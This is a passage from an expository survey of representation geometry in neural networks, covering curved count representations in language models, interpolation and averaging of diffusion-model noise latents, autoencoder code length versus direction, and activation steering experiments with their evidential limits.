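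The twisted shape is less remarkable than it looks in the plot, because PCA produces a similar picture from almost any gradual sequence. One example is a random walk in a high-dimensional space, where each point is the previous one plus an independent random step. By a standard result, the first six principal components hold about 91% of the walk's variance, and its projections onto them are smooth waves that together look like a twisted curve.

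The cosines provide better evidence. In a random walk, the cosine between a given point and the others (measured from the mean) falls with distance, becomes negative and stays negative. In Haiku, the cosine between two counts was negative at moderate distances and positive again at larger ones. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing" and found it in the average activations, the probe vectors and the dictionary directions.

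Both the bends and the ringing could come from fitting many distinguishable values into few dimensions. On a straight line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so a line for 150 counts would need very long vectors at one end. Layer normalisation would then squeeze that end into a small range of angles. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would avoid this, but it would take 150 dimensions and make counts 42 and 43 no more alike than 42 and 142. A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between these two arrangements.

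Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the compromise with values on a circle, each of which should be similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to everything else. In 150 dimensions this is easy. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five largest eigenvectors of the table of cosines. As with the months, these eigenvectors are waves: a constant, a sine and cosine that go round once, and a pair that go round twice. If all five have equal weight, the value at angle θ has the position

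(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5,

and two values separated by an angle θ have the cosine (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5.

| Separation | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 72° | 0 |
| 108° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 |
| 180° | 0.2 |

The cosine falls to zero, becomes negative and rises again because five waves are too few to cancel one another everywhere outside the central peak. The second pair of waves also lengthens the curve to 8.9, compared with 6.3 for a plain circle of radius 1, so the same number of values can lie about 40% further apart without any vector becoming longer.

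They obtained the same shape from a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball. Modell and colleagues' plots of colours, years and dates from real models look similar. This similarity makes the packing explanation plausible but doesn't show that training optimises the same quantity.

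The values are unevenly spaced along Haiku's curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary entries that cover it, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the model distinguishes short lines more finely than long ones. Only two or three are active at a time, but together the ten closely reproduce the 150 averages.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested how well a regular helix describes such a curve. At layer 5 of the model it studied, a fixed helix explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. The researchers then trained small sets of additional weights for different goals. Training on line breaking gave an average error of 4.6 characters and raised the fit to the helix only slightly, to 73%. Training the activations to follow the helix raised the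 fit to 93% but left a larger error of 7.3 characters, so a closer fit to the helix does not necessarily make line breaking more accurate.

### How the model computes with the curve

To detect the end of a line, Haiku has to compare the current character count with the line width. It stores the width on a second curve, at the newline tokens. An attention head can compare the two because it multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and each earlier token's activation by another, then takes the inner product of the results. A large inner product makes the head attend to the corresponding earlier token.

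Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe vector for each character count and each line width and compared the two sets. In the activations, each count was most similar to the equal width, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by the matrices of one attention head, each count best matched a slightly larger width, with a cosine of almost 1. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no pattern.

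This comparison requires the counts and widths to lie on a curve. If the count i and the width k were positions on straight lines, the head could only compute something like i × k, which grows with both instead of peaking where they nearly match. On a curve, the matrices can rotate one set of positions relative to the other so that the inner product is largest at a chosen offset.

Measuring the remaining space takes several heads. The output of the first head is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads use different offsets, so their outputs change most over other ranges, and the sum of all the outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values. Building the original count also takes several heads. In layer 0, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only in their sum. Five of these heads predict the count with an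 R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

At about 90% of its depth, Haiku represents the space left on a line and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Whether the word fits depends on the difference between these two quantities, so a hyperplane can separate the cases where it fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived this hyperplane from average activations and tested it on real text. In 91% of comparisons, it ranked a position that needed a line break above one that didn't.

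### Directions for words the model could say

Other measurements start from the model's vocabulary instead of a known quantity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. Let h_ℓ be an activation at layer ℓ and h_final a last-layer activation at the same or a later token. The matrix of derivatives ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ describes how a small change in h_ℓ affects h_final. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts to get J_ℓ. Each row of W_U J_ℓ, where W_U is the unembedding matrix, is a vector for one word or word fragment.

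In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the vectors for verbalizable concepts lie in a small subspace, and their readings are mostly noise. From about 38% of the model's depth, they span most of the activation space, so verbalizable concepts are not confined to a separate region. They are restricted instead by how few are active at once. The researchers describe an activation's verbalizable part as a sum of at most about 25 of these vectors with positive weights, so the possible sums form narrow cones spread throughout the space.

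The figure of 25 comes from adding vectors one at a time until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than the next one chosen from a set of random directions would. The median number of vectors was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the early ones. At this number, the vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than the random set did. The comparison is needed because the best vectors chosen from a large vocabulary always explain some of the variance. For example, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions account for about 8% of a random vector's squared length.

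The 25 strongest readings may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the single word "shark", the readings also included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the 25 strongest readings at any point. When the 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them appeared within a few items, including words the model had not yet read. The researchers conclude that the model represents the shared category through its members. Overlap between the vectors could also contribute, since a strong reading for "shark" raises the readings of any words whose vectors have a positive cosine with the activation's "shark" component.

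Most of the variance in Sonnet's activations is not verbalizable, but the later layers respond unusually strongly to the part that is. In the middle layers, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately amplified verbalizable directions roughly ten times as much as random directions. It did not amplify the output directions of individual neurons more than random ones.

### Placements that recur and structure inherited from text

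The density of latents is uneven and depends on what one counts, so a single figure for how tightly a model packs its concepts would hide differences. Whole activations can be 8 degrees apart because they share an offset, while the dictionary directions within them spread by similar amounts along dozens of axes. Large lengths and cosines often come from the offset or from massive activations, and a property such as the language of a text can lie in the small part that remains.

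All the transformers in the table above have an offset, as does GPT-J, with its distant centroid. The number of dominant axes varies greatly between models. Rippled curves also recur, and Gurnee and colleagues cite examples in GPT-2's vectors for token positions and in the curve detectors of Inception v1, an image classifier. The evidence for lobes is narrower because Li and colleagues tested only one model and mainly one layer.

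Models may all share a structure because their training data is similar, so finding it in many models does not show that they use it. Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to the columns for the twelve months in their word lists, without any network, and the months formed a circle. A model that merely preserved these statistics would have the same circle in its activations. A plot of the circle in Mistral 7B therefore cannot show whether the model uses it to calculate.

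The character count is harder to explain as an inheritance, because the tokens do not contain it and the model must compute it. The matrices of the boundary heads also fit the curve at a useful offset, while those of a random head do not. Weights can thus provide evidence of use that activations cannot. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe supports claims near the bottom of this ranking, while claims near the top require an intervention with a measured change in behaviour. By that standard, the lobes in Gemma are evidence only that a feature is present in the activations.

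## Experiments that move latents and watch the output

A probe can find a concept in a model's activations even if later layers don't use it. To learn whether a direction affects the output, a researcher can change a latent along that direction, run the rest of the model, and compare the new output with the original. This kind of experiment, called an intervention, can also distinguish between explanations that fit the same observations. For example, if all the French texts in a collection are news reports, a direction computed from them might represent French, news style, or both. A researcher could add that direction to the activation of an English love letter and see whether the model continues in French or in the style of a newspaper.

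Interventions can also test claims about shape. If ordinary latents lie in a thin shell or along a curve, and the model depends on this, then moving a latent off it should damage the output. Noise vectors are the easiest latents to test because their distribution is known exactly.

### The midpoint of two noise vectors

The obvious way to blend two generated pictures is to average their noise vectors X and Y and run the generator on the result. The squared norm of the average is

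‖(X + Y)/2‖² = (‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² + 2 X·Y)/4.

In D dimensions, the terms in the brackets average D, D and 0, so the midpoint has a norm of about √(D/2), or 71% of the usual √D. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has latents with 36,864 coordinates, so the midpoint's norm is about 136 instead of 192. Norms in this space have a standard deviation of 0.71, which puts the midpoint's norm about 80 standard deviations below the usual value.

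White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, pointed out this problem with an example in 100 dimensions, where the norm falls from 10 to 7. As a remedy he proposed spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which Ken Shoemake had introduced in 1985 for animating rotations. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, the point a fraction t of the way along the path is

[sin((1 − t)θ) X + sin(tθ) Y] / sin θ.

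Two noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so spherical interpolation gives each a weight of 0.71 at the midpoint instead of 0.5, which restores the norm to √D. For vectors of equal length, this midpoint has the same direction as the ordinary average, so comparing the images generated from the two isolates the effect of length.

White's evidence was strips of pictures that looked weak in the middle of the straight path but not in the middle of the arc. Bodin and colleagues measured the difference on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They inverted photographs from 50 classes into latents, paired the latents within each class, and generated pictures along paths between 1,250 pairs. They used a classifier to check whether the pictures still belonged to the class. They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better, which is the distance between a Gaussian fitted to a classifier's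 activations for real images and another fitted to its activations for generated images.

| Path between the latents | Pictures in the right class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9% | 199 |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Numerical search for likely norms | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| Bodin and colleagues' correction | 67.4% | 38.9 |

The large gap between the first two rows is good evidence that the generator depends on the length of its noise vector. A likely reason is that the midpoint is ordinary Gaussian noise with half the expected variance. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note in *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* that noise with standard deviation σ lies near radius σ√D. A norm of 136 would therefore be normal for σ = 0.71. A network trained to remove noise with σ = 1 would subtract more noise than there is, and the result should look too smooth. In *Addressing degeneracies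 in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, Landolsi and Kahl (2025) do describe such pictures as washed out and lacking detail.

### A typical length is not enough

In D dimensions, a vector whose coordinates all equal 1 has norm √D, which is the norm around which samples from a standard Gaussian concentrate. The Gaussian's density depends only on the norm, so this constant vector has the same density as a real sample of that norm. But when Bodin and colleagues gave such vectors to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, generation failed, while real samples rescaled to the same norm produced realistic pictures.

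The Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction, so the constant vector has the same probability density as any other point on the sphere. But the network processes it differently, because each coordinate corresponds to a position and channel in a picture. The coordinates of a noise sample for Stable Diffusion 2.1 average within about 0.005 of 0, while those of the constant vector average 1. The network was not trained to handle an input with the same value everywhere.

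Bodin and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a latent's coordinates look like draws from a bell curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap, across all values, between the share of coordinates below a value and the share expected from a bell curve. Bodin and colleagues applied it to the latents of 200 inverted photographs. With few inversion steps, most latents had p-values of 10⁻⁵⁰ or lower. With more steps, the p-values rose to around 0.001 and the reconstructed photographs improved.

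Many latents reproduced their photograph well but still failed the test, and blends made from them were often poor. A latent can therefore encode one picture well and still be a bad starting point for moving elsewhere. Bodin and colleagues avoided many of the bad blends by accepting only latents that passed both checks. However, the test ignores the order of the coordinates, so sorting a sample's values from smallest to largest across the image would not change the p-value.

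### Weighted sums that keep the distribution

Slerp interpolates between two latents, but people also want to combine three or more, or to subtract one. Bodin and colleagues' correction works for any weighted sum. If the latents are independent and every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, each coordinate of the sum y = Σ wₖxₖ has variance β = Σ wₖ², and dividing y by √β restores the variance to 1.

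For example, take 50% of one latent, 30% of another and 20% of a third. Then β = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 and √β = 0.616. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 the uncorrected sum has a norm of about 118. After division the weights are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.32, and the norm is 192. These weights are also the cosines between the result and the three originals. An analogy such as x₁ + x₂ − x₃ has the opposite problem, because β is 3 and the sum is 73% too long, but the same division corrects it. If the latents have a mean μ other than 0, the formula becomes

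z = (1 − α/√β) μ + y/√β, with α = Σ wₖ.

An earlier method in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) also made combinations match the original distribution, and it produced sharper, more saturated pictures than uncorrected sums did.

For two perpendicular latents of equal length, the correction and slerp follow the same arc at different speeds. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the corrected point is 18 degrees from the nearer latent, while the slerp point at t = 0.25 is 22.5 degrees from it. If the comparison used evenly spaced weights, part of the correction's small advantage in the table may come from staying closer to real images.

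The correction also lets researchers map a subspace of the latent space. Bodin and colleagues took the latents of five sports cars, computed the five-dimensional subspace they span, and generated a picture for each point on a grid inside it. All the pictures showed plausible cars. The prompt asked for a sports car every time, so the noise determined only which car appeared, and the result does not mean that cars fill a flat region of the noise space.

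### The average of many frogs

Landolsi and Kahl averaged the noise latents of photographs of tree frogs and other ImageNet classes in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, rescaling each average to the usual norm. Averages of a few latents gave good pictures, but averages of dozens gave degenerate ones, even though their norm was correct. If a concept had a centre in the noise space, averaging the latents of many examples should have found it.

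Inversion leaves the same small trace d in every latent, so each latent is d plus its own noise. Averaging N latents leaves d unchanged but shrinks the noise by a factor of √N. Rescaling the average to full length multiplies both by about √N, which returns the noise to its normal size but makes d about √N times too large. If one channel averages 0.05 instead of 0 in every latent, it will average about 0.4 after 64 latents are combined. Landolsi and Kahl measured the channel averages and found roughly this growth.

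They also tested two other explanations. The first was that inverted frogs cluster because the photographs don't match the model's representation of "tree frog", but the failure persisted when they generated frogs with the model, disturbed the pictures slightly and inverted those. The second was that the decoder can't handle shifted values, so they shifted part of a latent before the diffusion process in one test and after it in another. The shift after diffusion affected only the matching part of the picture and was hardly visible until it was large, which suggests that the noise-predicting network is the sensitive part.

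Their remedy is to subtract each channel's average before rescaling and add it back unamplified afterwards. This greatly improved the pictures, although colours were still too saturated with very many inputs. Bodin and colleagues' formula also multiplies an average by √N, so it amplifies a shared trace just as much. The proof for that formula assumes that the latents are true samples, but latents obtained by inverting photographs are only approximately so.

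With true samples, the rescaled average of a hundred latents is another random noise vector, with a cosine of only 0.1 with each of the latents averaged. Any frog in the resulting picture would have to come from the prompt, so these experiments give no reason to think that a concept has a centre in the noise space.

### Direction and length in image codes

The codes of an image autoencoder are a different case, because training determines where they lie. Meral and colleagues tested what the decoder uses from the vector at each position in their three encoders. They split each vector into its length and direction, then swapped either the lengths or the directions with those of another image of the same class. Swapping the lengths barely changed the decoded image, but swapping the directions made it look almost like the other image.

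They repeated the test with averages over the whole data set and measured the change with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical pictures. Replacing the lengths gave a distance of 0.04 to 0.08 for two encoders and 0.18 for the third, VA-VAE. Replacing the directions gave 0.88 to 0.93 for all three.

The comparison is biased towards direction, though. Two roughly perpendicular vectors of equal length are 1.4 times that length apart, whereas lengths vary by only 16 to 23%, so exchanging directions moves a vector about five times as far as exchanging lengths. A fairer test would turn each vector by 10 to 20 degrees, which moves it about as far as a typical change in length. The result is also consistent with the failure of straight-line midpoints in the noise space, where the change in length was far outside the normal range.

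Meral and colleagues then asked whether training wastes effort on length. A flow-matching model learns the velocity that carries noise z₀ to a code z₁ along a straight line, and this velocity is z₁ − z₀. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have lengths r₀ and r₁, the part of the velocity that changes the length at the start of the path makes up a share

r₀² / (r₀² + r₁²)

of its squared size. For equal lengths this is 50%, which is what Meral and colleagues measured for two of the encoders. For REPA-E FLUX.1, whose codes have an average length of only 1.38 against 3.94 for the noise, the formula gives 89%, and they measured about 90%.

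To remove this component, they rescaled every position's vector to length √d, retrained the decoder, and replaced the straight path with spherical linear interpolation (slerp). They also removed any part of the network's predicted velocity that would change the length. On the FLUX.2 encoder, the new model needed about 2.2 times fewer training steps to reach an FID of 30.

| Codes | Path from noise to code | FID |
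|---|---|---|
| Original | Straight | 26.35 |
| Original | Length and direction interpolated separately | 27.26 |
| Fixed length | Straight | 22.85 |
| Fixed length | Arc | 20.55 |

Fixing the length accounts for about 60% of the gain. The second row is some evidence against the idea that straight paths do harm by leaving the shell, because its path avoids the interior and still does slightly worse than the straight one. The shells are also thick in 16 or 32 dimensions, and the straight paths stray only 1.4 to 2.5 standard deviations from them, compared with 80 for the midpoint of two full noise vectors. Without the constraint on predicted velocities, the arc has an FID of 25.79, which is worse than that of the straight path between codes of fixed length.

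The explanation that Meral and colleagues prefer, that a model learns faster when it doesn't have to predict length, seems better. The advantage shrinks with longer training, from 23% after 80 passes through the data to 9% after 200. For FLUX.2, fixing the length also increases the distance between real and reconstructed images from 0.49 to 1.07 on the FID scale, so the lengths do carry some information.

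### Gaps between clusters

White suspected in 2016 that the latent spaces of VAEs contain "dead zones", regions that the codes of real images never occupy. Ascarate and colleagues argue something similar about their VAE with 128 latent dimensions. When they decoded random samples from the Gaussian that its codes are supposed to follow, the images did not look like digits. Their explanation is that the sphere's volume is so large, and the codes of the training images so far apart, that a random sample almost always lands in an empty region.

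Each code is described by a length and 127 angles, and a penalty pushes the angles away from 90 degrees to squeeze the codes into a small region. Random samples from that region decoded to digits nearly as good as the training images. On CIFAR-10, the squeezed VAEs balanced reconstruction and generation better with 50 to 1,000 latent dimensions.

The digit experiment changes both the VAE and the distribution its codes are sampled from. Ascarate and colleagues drew codes for the standard VAE from the Gaussian, but drew codes for the squeezed one from a distribution fitted to its actual codes. Fitting a distribution to the standard VAE's codes as well would show how much of the improvement comes from squeezing.

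Sparseness alone also can't explain why random samples produce bad pictures. If the codes covered the sphere evenly, the code of a new photograph would be as far from all the training codes as a random sample is, yet a VAE can usually reconstruct new photographs. The random samples must differ from real codes in some other way, most likely because real codes occupy only part of the sphere. The clustering of codes by digit also suggests this. Ascarate and colleagues did not measure the gaps between clusters, so we don't know how wide they are or whether they cause the bad pictures.

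### Adding a concept direction

Moving a latent along a concept direction is a more specific test than blending. White computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the average latent of unsmiling faces from the average latent of smiling faces. Adding this vector to a face's latent gave the face a smile, and subtracting it removed a smile.

Removing a smile with White's smile vector also made a face more masculine. About 53% of the women in his photographs smiled but only 40% of the men, so the difference between the average latents of smiling and unsmiling faces was partly a difference between women and men. White fixed this by duplicating images until smiles were equally common in both groups. A vector for sharpening had a similar fault, because the people who labelled the images had tended to call dark ones blurry. Instead of using their labels, White blurred a set of images himself and took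 the difference between the average latents before and after.

The smile vector worked better for editing faces than for detecting smiles. White also used it as a probe vector, classifying faces by its inner product with their latents. The classifications were correct 87% of the time in a VAE but only 68% in a GAN (a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator), although moving along the vector changed smiles in the GAN too. A poor encoder could partly explain the gap, but one would also expect such a gap if concept directions and probe vectors differ.

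Researchers call the same operation steering when they apply it to a language model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes it as replacing an activation *h* with *h* + *m*·*a*, where *a* is a concept direction and *m* is the strength. In contrastive activation addition, a common form of steering, *a* is the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts. The smile vector is also a difference between two averages.

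Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation before it enters a layer, changes the effect of the added vector. If h has length 64 and is perpendicular to a, which has length 1, then m = 16 turns the activation 14 degrees towards a. After rescaling, the readings of all other concepts fall to 97% of their former values. With m = 64 they fall to 71%, and with m = 640 to 10%. A strong push therefore shrinks all the other concepts as it adds one, which may explain some of the loss of fluency that researchers report at high strengths.

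*Angular Steering* (2025) points out that if an activation's length stays fixed, adding a direction rotates the activation towards it, and deleting the direction rotates the activation to exactly 90 degrees from it. Some methods therefore rotate the activation directly. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) rescales the activation to length 1, rotates it, and restores the original length. It also sets a smaller target for activations that were nearly perpendicular to the concept direction, so that steering disturbs unrelated text less.

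It is less clear whether steering should preserve the length of the activations. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested probes on seven language models and four sets of concepts. The probes did about as well after the activations were rescaled to length 1, and probes given only the length performed near chance. Yet when a model was steered strongly, the length could still determine whether it produced usable text. Changing the length may therefore damage the output even when a probe can't detect the concept from the length.

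### Straight paths and curved ones

The midpoint problem also arises for concepts with ordered values. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 22% of the radius from the centre, roughly equally far from every day. The shorter arc between them would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or a straight line, and recorded the probabilities of the answers, averaged over 16 prompts.

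Along the curve, probability moved steadily from each day to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between nonadjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. The results were similar for months, letters and ages.

They also fitted a curve to the answer probabilities, and compared distances between values in the activations with distances along this second curve.

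| Concept | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because distance along a curve is the sum of the gaps between neighbouring values. Any two open curves that pass through the same letters in the same order, with fairly even gaps, will therefore have almost perfectly correlated distances. This would be true even if each letter had its own orthogonal direction and the activations formed no smooth curve.

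The steering result is stronger evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the model uses a continuous curve. The curve from Monday to Thursday was constructed to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, and a chain of straight segments between the same averages would also pass through the days in order. Gupta and colleagues found abrupt jumps between days in the same model. Averaging over 16 prompts could make such jumps look gradual if they happen at slightly different points for different prompts.

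Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the answer probabilities follow their natural path, and the activations they found traced the bends of the original curve. This result is harder to dismiss because the search targeted only the output probabilities.

Other work supports this conclusion in less detail. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a model's estimate of an average between 300 and 700. It reports that steering in a straight line moves the predictions away from the target distributions, while following a curve through the activations keeps them closer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a nonlinear form of PCA to find curved paths for behaviours, which, unlike the days, have no obvious order. It also reports better control than with straight steering. *MetaSteer* (2026) trains a network to choose a change based on the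 context, instead of following a fixed path.

### What a changed output can prove

If adding a direction changes the output as predicted, the direction is sufficient to cause the effect, but the model may not use that direction in ordinary text. In the toy model with cats and French, the probe vector for cats was (1, −0.75) and the direction for French was (0, 1). Subtracting two units of French from an empty activation gives (0, −2), which raises the cat reading to 1.5. Adding any vector with a positive inner product with the probe vector also raises the reading, and about half of all directions meet that condition. A researcher who saw the model begin to write about cats after the subtraction might therefore wrongly conclude that (0, −1) is its direction for cats.

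A removal experiment tests whether a model can do without a latent direction. Prieto and colleagues' network for directions between cities worked well when they kept only the coordinates for location and mostly failed when they removed them. Together, these two results are much better evidence that the network normally uses those coordinates than steering alone would be. Removal can also mislead, because a model that stores the same information in two places may work just as well after a researcher deletes one copy.
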